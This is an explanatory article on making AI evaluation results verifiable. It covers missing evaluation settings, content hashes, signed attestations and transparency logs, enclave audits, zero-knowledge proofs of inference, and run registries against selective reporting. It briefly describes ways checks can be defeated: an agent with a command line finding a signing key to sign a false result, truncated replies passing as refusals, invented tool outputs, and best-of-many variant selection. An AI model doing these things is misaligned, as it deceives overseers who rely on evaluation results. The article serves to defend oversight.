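A single missing field can make a result unusable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. A program adds up the model's loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual text a low probability. It then divides by the length of the text:

perplexity = e^(total loss / N)

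N can be the number of tokens or the number of words. The evaluation scripts of GPTQ, a compression method, use tokens. The LM Evaluation Harness reports perplexity per word and per byte. Batzner and colleagues compare the token and word versions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

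Suppose an engineer compresses Llama-2-7B, measures a perplexity of 8.79 per word, and finds a published perplexity of 5.47 per token for the original. If both figures are given without units, the compression appears to have made the model much worse, even though the compressed model predicts the text exactly as well as the original, with the same total loss.

No single factor converts per-token perplexity to per-word perplexity, because models split text differently. Dividing the logarithm of the per-word figure by that of the per-token figure gives about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and about 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. The gap between the models therefore depends on the unit used, with OPT's perplexity twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word.

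### What Evaluation Cards found missing

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 4, 2026. It groups the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, treating parts of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in a math test, separately.

For each combination, the tool checks whether the record includes the temperature and the output limit. For agent tests, it also checks for the harness, the plan (the sequence of steps the scaffold follows) and the limits on time, messages or tokens. It gives a warning if any of these fields is empty.

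| What is missing | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one required field | 96.5% |
| Output limit | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan, agent tests only | 100% |
| Limits, agent tests only | 100% |

These figures imply that at least 93.0% of the combinations lack both the temperature and the output limit. Most sources therefore give neither.

The check does not require the prompt, the dataset version, the judge, the random seed or the hardware. The test of 2,000 harmful requests would pass if its record listed a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,000 tokens, even if it did not name a judge. So the 3.5% of combinations that pass are not necessarily reproducible.

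Developers' records were less complete than outsiders' records for the same models and benchmarks. The database had results from both the model's developer and someone else for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. Because the pairs are the same, the gap can't be explained by developers reporting on different benchmarks, but it could still come from a difference in how the results reached the database.

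Reuel and colleagues also gave each benchmark a completeness score, the share of 28 fields that its documentation fills in. The median was 10.7%, or three fields. This low figure mainly reflects how few benchmark descriptions another program had generated. Many of the fields come from those descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark did not. Among benchmarks with reported results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper could still score 11% if it had no generated description.

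### When two sources disagree

Missing settings would matter less if several groups tested each model on each benchmark and agreed. But 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark have results from only one party. For the other 1.8%, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. They give two rates:

- 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters had such a difference, which is about 65 of roughly 900 pairs.
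- 51.9% of the groups in which several organizations had scores on the same metric did, or 94 of 181.

The gap probably exists because most of the 900 pairs have no metric on which the tool can compare two organizations' scores. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from only 181 groups, or 0.4% of all the combinations. These groups are also unusual, because several organizations are most likely to test the same model when both the model and the benchmark are popular.

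Some of the disagreements may be errors in matching. The database contains many spellings of each name, and a program matches those that refer to the same thing. In a manual check of 200 cases each, the program correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. If it merges two different benchmarks, their scores will appear to conflict. In one disagreement from the paper, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 includes models of very different sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different ones.

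Other gaps between scores probably come from the setup. QwQ-32B scored 76.4% on MMLU-Pro according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, 70.4% on the benchmark's own leaderboard and 12.0% on Hugging Face's. Random guessing gives about 10% on a test with ten options per question, so the Hugging Face run likely had a problem with its prompt, scoring or output limit. The recorded settings could have helped narrow down the cause.

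The number of disagreements also depends on how the tool groups results. For MMLU-Pro, the paper's text reports six models with conflicting scores from different parties, while a screenshot of the website shows 82 of 172. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers exceeds it.

### Missing from the database or missing altogether

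A setting may have been published even if its field is empty. A contributor who copies a leaderboard usually gets the model's name and score, while the temperature may be in a paper's appendix or in the code. For instance, one of Reuel and colleagues' own example records contains GPT-4o's scores from Stanford's HELM and lists both the harness version and the serving platform as "unknown". The contributor had copied a summary file from the leaderboard. HELM's run files include the temperature and output limit, and Every Eval Ever has a converter that reads those files.

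The 100% figure for agent tests is suspicious for the same reason. Inspect's logs contain a plan and limits, and the Inspect converter copies both, so a rate of exactly 100% suggests that the agent results did not come from Inspect logs or that the fields got lost on the way. Some of the missing information is public, such as Terminal-Bench's time limits and the logs behind SWE-bench's leaderboard. "Plan" is Inspect's term, so an evaluator who uses a different scaffold may describe it fully without producing anything that fits the field.

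Copying could also explain part of the difference between developers and outsiders. The database takes some of its scores from LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores from many places and notes whether the developer reported them. The converter for LLM Stats keeps the score and the address of the original source, but Batzner and colleagues do not mention generation settings in their description of it. A temperature setting that a developer gave in a footnote would be lost in the copying.

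Some fields are empty because there is nothing to enter. Several reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting, so a complete report on them would still count as missing a value. A better format would let evaluators choose between "not recorded", "provider's default" and "not supported".

The settings may also be recorded privately, for example in a laboratory's Inspect logs, but a temperature left at its default may be hard to find there.

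To estimate how much of the gap comes from copying, researchers could draw 200 flagged results at random and search the original papers, appendices and code for the missing settings. If they found the temperature for 120 of them, better converters could close more than half of the gap. If they found it for only ten, evaluators would have to change what they publish to close most of it.

Until then, 96.5% is best read as the share of results whose basic settings database users cannot see. This is still a practical problem, because few people comparing models on a leaderboard will search 50 appendices. The EvalEval Coalition itself treats a missing field as the absence of a claim, not as an error.

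### Safety evaluations

The figures are of little use for judging how well developers document their own safety tests. Both datasets contain mainly public benchmark results, most of them for abilities such as math and coding. Developers usually describe tests for dangerous abilities in long reports released with new models, and they may share further details only with governments or outside evaluators.

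In the safety benchmark category of Evaluation Cards, only 0.8% of results come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Outsiders therefore often run the public safety benchmarks, but this does not mean that they repeat developers' private tests. For example, a developer's refusal rate on 2,000 unpublished requests would probably never enter the database.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were weaker on examples of the test material and on the exact conditions the developer used to bring out the model's abilities. The comparison covers only three reports, all from large companies,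 so it cannot show how common these gaps are across the industry. It does suggest that safety reports contain much more than a leaderboard row but still omit details that affect the score.

Judging by the two databases, a score taken from a public collection usually comes without its settings. Someone building a safety case on published scores therefore has to get the settings from the evaluator or leave the score out.

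### What the guidance asks for

Several groups have written down what evaluators should report. Their lists overlap, but they are aimed at different readers.

That comparison used STREAM, a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer following it reports the exact model version, the active safeguards, the methods used to elicit the model's abilities, the number of test items and runs, and the scoring method. If a model did the grading, the developer also reports which model it was and how they validated it. These items include most of the dependencies in the 2,000-request test, although a reader would get them as prose.

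The US government's main text is NIST AI 800-2, "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. Its practices are voluntary. Reuel and colleagues' bibliography lists NIST AI 800-2 under the title of a different NIST draft, about misuse risks.

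The NIST draft focuses on what models can do. Its introduction, quoted in a comment from Princeton University, adds that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. According to NAAIMES (2026), the dependencies the draft discusses include the scaffold and the sandbox configuration. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, has written its own guidance on automated evaluations. That guidance leaves agent tests to other documents and excludes tests of safeguards, even automated refusal tests, so it would not apply to an evaluator testing whether a model refuses 2,000 harmful requests.

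The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires more of companies that sign it. Under its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to describe the tasks in each evaluation, how the developer ran and scored it, and how the developer elicited the model's abilities. It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may get only a summary, so the AI Office's copy could include settings that are missing from the company's website.

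Canada's AI safety institute gives the most specific advice about judge models. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED, it asks for the judge model's version and prompt, the code or equation behind the metric, and how much people checked automated scores. It also asks for the tested model's version, temperature, and system and user prompts. For datasets, it asks whether the data is public, when it was created, which languages it uses, and whether correct answers change over time, as with "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?"

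The Canadian text does not mention content hashes, commits, environment images or serving software. An evaluator could follow all of its advice on datasets, and readers still couldn't tell if someone later reworded 12 requests. These omissions are understandable because the guidance is for policymakers as well as engineers and mainly helps people interpret a result.

The EvalEval Coalition asks developers for something closer to a provenance record. Its list covers decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, the harness and its version, context handling, the test set and the number of attempts. An evaluator who uses a judge would also have to record the judge and its prompt.

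### Reasons to withhold details

Publishing everything about an evaluation can do harm. Some tests of chemical, biological or cybersecurity risks contain detailed instructions for making weapons or attacking computers, so releasing the questions and answers would spread those instructions. A list of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards. ISED recommends describing how the evaluator built and validated such a dataset and, where possible, adding artificial examples.

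Leakage is the other main reason. Once a test is on the internet, later models may train on it, so a high score may reflect memorization. ISED notes that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, and therefore concludes that only withholding a large part of a test substantially reduces the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has proposed levels that determine who can see which information about an evaluation. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make public the general method of analysis, the main findings, the limitations and the results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks would also get the full threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets would stay in the most restricted level. The level for some items can depend on the result,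 since a finding that a model is dangerous may be riskier to publish than a reassuring one.

These reasons apply to some parts of a record much more than to others. For the 2,000 harmful requests, the evaluator could divide it up as follows:

| Part of the record | Risk of publishing it | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Misuse and leakage | Number, topics, a few harmless examples and a hash |
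| Jailbreak prompts | Misuse | General type and a hash |
| Model's answers | Misuse, if some contain harmful details | Totals and a hash of the file |
| Grading prompt | Some, if it quotes harmful details | The text, or a shortened text and a hash |
| Judge, harness and serving software | Little | IDs, versions and commits |
| Temperature and limits | Little | The values |

The last row lists temperature and output limits, which the two projects found missing from most results. Neither hazardous content nor leakage is a good reason to omit them. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep a scaffold secret, but those hardly apply to a temperature setting. Lack of space and habit are more plausible explanations, though neither project tested this.

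### Publishing a hash without the content

The evaluator can publish a content hash for the parts that have to stay secret. Nobody can recover the requests from the hash of a file with 2,000 requests, and a model that trains on the hash learns nothing about the test. If the evaluator reports a compliance rate of 1.0% in March and 0.6% in June, readers can tell from matching hashes that the requests were the same. An auditor who later gets confidential access to the file can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the published one.

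An Every Eval Ever record can already include the hash and row count of the file with the individual results. If the evaluator later shared a private file, readers could check it against these values.

Hashes of single items need more care, because an outsider can guess a short text and check the guess against its hash. Suppose the evaluator took some of the 2,000 requests from a public list of 10,000. Anyone could hash all 10,000 and compare the results with the published hashes to find which ones were in the test. A developer could then train a model to refuse exactly those. Answers are even easier to guess. Every Eval Ever's item hashes cover both the prompt and the reference answer, so if a four-option test has public questions and secret answers, an outsider could recover each answer in at most four attempts.

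A secret key stops an outsider from confirming a guessed request by hashing it and comparing the result. The evaluator generates a long random string and uses it as the key in a keyed hash of every item. The evaluator has to keep the same key for later runs, since a new key would change every hash. An auditor needs both the key and the file. A single hash of the whole file is safe without a key as long as the file is not public, because an outsider would have to guess all 2,000 requests in the right order.

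A hash cannot replace the other information that ISED asks for, because it does not show whether the requests are realistic, the reference answers are correct or the topics match the claim in a safety case. Readers still need a description of the dataset, and someone they trust has to look at the items. The hash also does not show that the run used the file. An evaluator could publish the hash of one set of requests and test the model on another, by mistake or on purpose, and the report would look the same.

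## Signed attestations for evaluation results

A hash only helps if nobody can quietly replace it. An evaluator who keeps the results of the 2,000-request test in an ordinary folder could change the score from 1.0% to 0.5%, compute a new hash and save it over the old one. The file and the hash would then match. The edit history inside an Inspect log has the same weakness.

Software developers face a similar problem, because users want to know that nobody has swapped the package they are downloading. The tools built to detect such swaps can also protect evaluation results.

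### A statement about a results file

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced an artifact, such as a program or a results file. in-toto is a framework for writing such statements. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement's subject lists files and their digests, its predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and its predicate contains the claim. Software matches the statement to a file only by digest, not by name.

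SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, defines a predicate for provenance. It describes software builds, in which a platform turns source code into a program. An evaluation run is similar enough to fit, since a harness turns requests and a model into a results file. A shortened statement could look like this, with invented values:

```
subject: {name: results.json, digest: {sha256: (digest)}}
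predicateType: SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: harness run
    externalParameters: {model: lab/model-1, judge: lab/judge-latest, temperature: 0.7}
    resolvedDependencies:
      - {name: requests.jsonl, digest: {sha256: (digest)}}
      - {name: harness, digest: {gitCommit: (commit)}}
      - {name: judge, uri: lab/judge-march}
  runDetails:
    builder: {id: evaluator's test platform}
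    metadata: {invocationId: run-0314, startedOn: 2026-03-14T09:00:00Z}
    byproducts: {name: answers.jsonl, digest: {sha256: (digest)}}
```

The external parameters are the values a user chose, and the resolved dependencies are the files the run fetched. In SLSA's example, the branch "main" is a parameter and the commit it pointed to is a dependency. The judge's alias can likewise be a parameter and its snapshot a dependency, although a company-hosted judge has no digest that outsiders can check.

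SLSA recommends listing byproducts that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. The stored answers needed for rescoring meet both conditions.

Even at SLSA's strictest build level, completeness of the dependency list is "best effort", so a statement that omitted the pandas version behind the Entity-Matching problem could still conform. Readers also have to trust the builder, which SLSA defines to include the software, hardware and people that run the build and record its provenance.

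### Signing and logging the statement

To sign a statement, a program computes a signature from the statement and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one for a different statement. The Sigstore project's software-signing tools can also check the signer's identity, such as an email address, so a reader can require a signature from the auditor and reject one from the developer.

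Signing the record stops other people from altering it, but the evaluator can still sign a second version. A central database of digests would not solve the problem, because an insider or intruder could change it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains the alternative, an append-only log in which outsiders can detect any change to an old entry.

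The log hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change this final hash. Outside parties called witnesses keep earlier final hashes and check that each new version of the log only adds to the old one. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry takes about 20 hashes, because each level of pairing halves the number of hashes.

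Suppose the evaluator signs and logs the 1.0% result in March, then changes it to 0.5% in June and signs and logs the new file. Both entries have valid signatures, but the evaluator cannot remove the first. Anyone who searches the log for the evaluator's identity will find both and can ask why the result changed.

However, someone has to check the log, because a reader who receives only the June file, with its signature and proof of entry, will see nothing wrong. Trail of Bits has worked on a program that monitors Rekor, Sigstore's log, and alerts people when an identity they follow signs something.

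Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the current version of the log does not store the attestations themselves. If the evaluator deletes the March statement and nobody else has a copy, the log still shows that the evaluator signed something, but not the score. The log also no longer supplies signed timestamps, so the date must come from a separate timestamp service.

### Who writes the record

SLSA's *Build* levels depend on who creates the record and how well the platform protects it. For an evaluation, they would work roughly as follows:

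| Level | Record | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None required | None |
| 1 | Exists, but may be unsigned or incomplete | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs it | Against changes after the run |
| 3 | A hardened platform writes and signs it | Against changes during the run |

An evaluator who signs results on a laptop does not reach level 2, because the same person controls the run, the record and the key. At level 3, the platform must keep runs from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from the steps that users define. This matters for agent tests because an agent with a command line could otherwise find the key and sign a false result.

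### A small working example

insideLLMs, a small evaluation library, shows how little work basic signing takes. According to insideLLMs' *Verifiable Evaluation*, one command creates attestations for a finished run, a second signs them with Sigstore and a third checks the signatures. The check has an option to require a particular signer, which readers should use, since a stranger's valid signature proves little. The library is useful here as an example of the process, not as evidence that large laboratories work this way.

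A valid signature can cover an incomplete description. An example record in insideLLMs' *Artifacts* identifies the dataset by hash but the model only as "gpt-4o" from "openai". By default, insideLLMs also leaves out the Python version and the platform so that identical runs produce identical files.

For the same reason, insideLLMs calculates the start and end times from the run's ID instead of using the clock. Its *Determinism* page explains that the ID is a hash of the settings and dataset. The example record for GPT-4o starts in March 2009, long before the model existed. Suppose an evaluator runs the same test in March and June, and the company changes the model in between without renaming it. Both records will have the same ID and start time, and the change can show up only in the answers. A signed timestamp would help tell the runs apart, but it shows only that a record existed by a certain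 date, not when the run took place.

### Running the test in protected hardware

If the evaluator controls the computer, a signature cannot show that the run happened as described. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this by running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's operator. The hardware signs a hash of the software inside with a key that nobody can extract. An audit works like this:

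1. The enclave starts from a known software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement about both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and dataset.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It publishes the result in a transparency log, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, code and dataset.

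The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the requests. Users can later send prompts to the model in another enclave, which checks that the weights match those in the audit.

The paper describes the attestation as binding the model and test to the result, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and test. An implementation should also sign the result, or someone could attach a different score to a valid attestation.

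Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on ordinary processors (CPUs). They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to Llama 3.1 8B. The CPU runs, with and without the enclave, used a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits, while the graphics processor (GPU) run used 16 bits.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
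| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU, according to the paper's table. The paper also gives a figure of 21.7 times for the enclave, but in the table that is the ratio for an ordinary processor. If the 2,000 replies averaged 200 tokens each, generating them would take about 60 hours and $23 in the enclave, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the GPU. Most of the delay comes from not having a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

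The design can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model's lower MMLU scores are a reason not to assume that they do. An audit of the compressed model is therefore weaker evidence about the original than an audit of the original itself.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Repeating the audit on hardware from different companies would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the weights or the requests.

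For the 2,000 requests, the judge would also have to run inside the enclave. If the test code called a judge over the internet, the attestation would cover the calling code but not the judge model. Because only the overall result leaves the enclave, nobody could later rescore the answers with a better judge without changing the design.

### Proving the model's calculations

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing some of the inputs, such as a model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies this to evaluations. The system converts the model into a circuit, a set of equations that hold only if each step of the calculation is correct. The company runs the test as usual, then creates a proof for each output. Every proof includes a hash of the weights, so readers can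 check that all the outputs came from the same model.

The company can publish all the outputs with their proofs, which lets readers calculate other statistics, such as a separate score for each topic. Or it can add a proof that reveals only the final score, in which case readers have to check the code that calculates it.

A user can also challenge the company to prove that a later reply came from the tested weights. Passing the challenge shows that the company has those weights and that the weights can produce the reply, but not that the company used them to serve it.

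Proofs were extremely slow in 2024. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds per proof and a 219-gigabyte key for a small language model with 250,000 parameters, and every token required its own proof. At 200 tokens per reply, the 2,000-request test would have taken about 35 years if the proofs ran one after another.

Other systems soon handled larger models. *DiFR* (2025) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and still considers such proofs impractical for production. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Even if each of the 2,000 requests used that many tokens, the proofs would cost $128 and take about 51 hours.

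Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At one proof per request, ten runs of the test would produce that many. The system is therefore meant for models with public weights.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the model's weights. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but under a looser rule that does not require each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. In a test of harmful requests, someone could therefore make compliance look like refusal by cutting a reply before the harmful details.

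FlashProve also limits how many batches of proofs can use one commitment to the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for companies' production services, removes this limit by giving each proof fresh protection.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another approach, which runs faster by proving less. It reveals values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. Committing to a full run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove it with zkLLM.

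The proofs from these systems may also cover a slightly different model from the one people use. Sable replaces the usual decimal arithmetic with integers, because rounding in ordinary inference can vary between machines. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The effect on scores can be much smaller. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, but the difference in refusal rates could be larger or smaller. A company that wants the proof to cover its service has to serve the integer version to its users.

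In an agent test, the model's calculations are only part of the run. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models don't cover the rest of the run, so a provider could invent a tool's output to steer the agent. The model that judges the results is separate and would need its own proofs.

### Problems the designs can and cannot catch

The table assumes that readers check the signatures and that the hardware and cryptography work as intended.

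| Problem | Signature and public log | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the result after publication | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The evaluator invents the model's answers | No | Prevented | Prevented for the steps the proof covers |
| The company later serves a different model | No | Detectable if users also reach the model through an enclave | Detectable if the company proves later replies |
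| The record omits a dependency | No | Partly, since the hashes cover the enclave's contents | Partly, since the proof covers the model's calculation |
| The requests are unrealistic or the judge is poor | No | No | No |
| The evaluator leaves out unfavorable runs | No | No | No |

A signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the March judge mistook sarcastic refusals for compliance, the signed score of 1.0% would still be wrong. South and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their proofs. A developer could train a model to do well on the chosen tests, honestly prove its scores, and serve that same model, even if it performs badly elsewhere.

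### When signing is worth the cost

Signing usually adds little to internal regression tests, which check whether a recent change made a model worse. The people who run these tests also use the results, so they have no reason to forge them. Mistakes are more likely, and automatic records with a backup that most of the team cannot edit protect against them.

A result that may later support a safety case is an exception, because a signature made in June cannot show that the record existed in March. Adding an entry to Rekor takes only a few seconds. Setting up keys and identities takes longer, but a team does most of that work only once.

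Signing is more useful in a third-party audit, because the developer and the auditor may later disagree about what the auditor tested. The auditor can sign the results, and the developer can sign a statement containing the hash of the tested weights. That statement prevents the developer from later claiming to have supplied a different model, although the auditor still cannot confirm that the service used those weights. An enclave is worth considering when the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the requests.

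A regulator can most simply protect the evidence it receives by keeping its own copy, which the company cannot change. A signature also makes it hard for the company to deny making the statement. According to SLSA, signed records deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs.

A public log helps when people outside the regulator need to check that the evidence has not changed. It also reveals when the company signs something, which may expose the timing of confidential tests. Organizations can run the log software themselves, according to Sigstore's *Rekor* documentation. A company that does so should still give outside witnesses the log's final hashes, since otherwise it could rewrite the whole log.

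## Registers of all runs as a check on selective reporting

A complete, signed record of one run can be accurate and still mislead, because it does not show how many other runs there were. An evaluator could test a model ten times, sign all ten results and publish only the best. A run registry, in which evaluators list every run, including those they never publish, would reveal the other nine.

### The best of ten attempts

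Suppose a company will release a model only if it complies with at most 20 of the 2,000 harmful requests. The model's true compliance rate is 1.35%, or 27 requests on average, so it should fail. If every request has the same 1.35% chance of getting a harmful reply, the model will still pass in about 10% of runs.

The model therefore fails a single run with probability 0.9. If the runs are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, so

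P(at least one pass) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 65%

If each of k independent attempts passes with probability p, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A reader who knows about all ten attempts can compensate by requiring a better result, such as a limit of 15 requests instead of 20. The same model then passes a single run less than 1% of the time, and at least one of ten runs about 8% of the time.

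Real attempts are rarely independent. At temperature zero, a second run on the same requests may produce nearly the same replies, and ten variants of one model tend to comply with the same requests. The table is based on the assumptions that the scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of attempts has the same correlation.

| Correlation between attempts | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
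|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 21% |
| 1 | 10% |

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied companies that test several variants privately and submit the best. In their examples, 27 correlated variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strong the correlation is. Outsiders can't see the losing variants, so they don't know how many there were or how correlated they were. Even someone with the data has to decide which correlation to use. For one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual test questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects.

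One solution is to calculate how many hidden attempts a company could have made with its published lead still being statistically significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be significant even assuming no hidden attempts. One of the other three would not be significant if the company had tried three or more variants.

Picking the top score from a public list has a similar effect. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the two leaders among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified owe 0.9 of their 79.2 percentage points to luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The number of entries is public, so a statistician can correct for this luck. A run registry would make the same correction possible for attempts that companies now keep private.

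### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Companies can also test unreleased models there under invented names.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and tracked which companies owned the anonymous models. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate ranking for images. Google had ten. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

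The researchers did not have the scores of Meta's variants, so they used simulation to estimate the benefit of choosing the best one. Their paper's summary box gives an increase in the best score of about 100 points with ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points with 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second implies about 27.

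LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose. The company puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that keeps the better of two scores benefits from this noise. If the intervals of roughly ±21 points are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 16 points higher than a single copy. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that may include a real difference in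 quality.

Singh and colleagues also call the practice undisclosed, but LMArena points to a policy on unreleased models that LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published in March 2024. LMArena adds that any company may submit private variants if there is capacity. Readers cannot tell from either point how many variants preceded a particular score.

A better record of the model could have prevented another problem with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

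### What Arena has changed

Companies can still test several variants privately. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, Arena shares the results only with the company and then removes the model. The newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps this rule. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 private tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

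Other rules have become stricter. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The models Arena has retired are on a public list.

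Fresh votes reduce the benefit of a lucky score. If a variant gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 votes and then received 9,000 new ones, the luck would contribute only about three points to the combined score. New votes don't remove the real advantage a company gains by choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this kind of selection a good use of the site, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

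Singh and colleagues go further, recommending that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would in effect make the site a run registry for its own test. The site could do this easily because every test already passes through its computers.

A fixed test such as the 2,000 requests receives no fresh votes, so a lucky score stays lucky until someone runs the test again.

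### Registered drug trials

Medicine has had compulsory registers for much longer. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where researchers must register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Each entry lists the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and primary outcome, which is the main result researchers will use to judge the treatment. Many major journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

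*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
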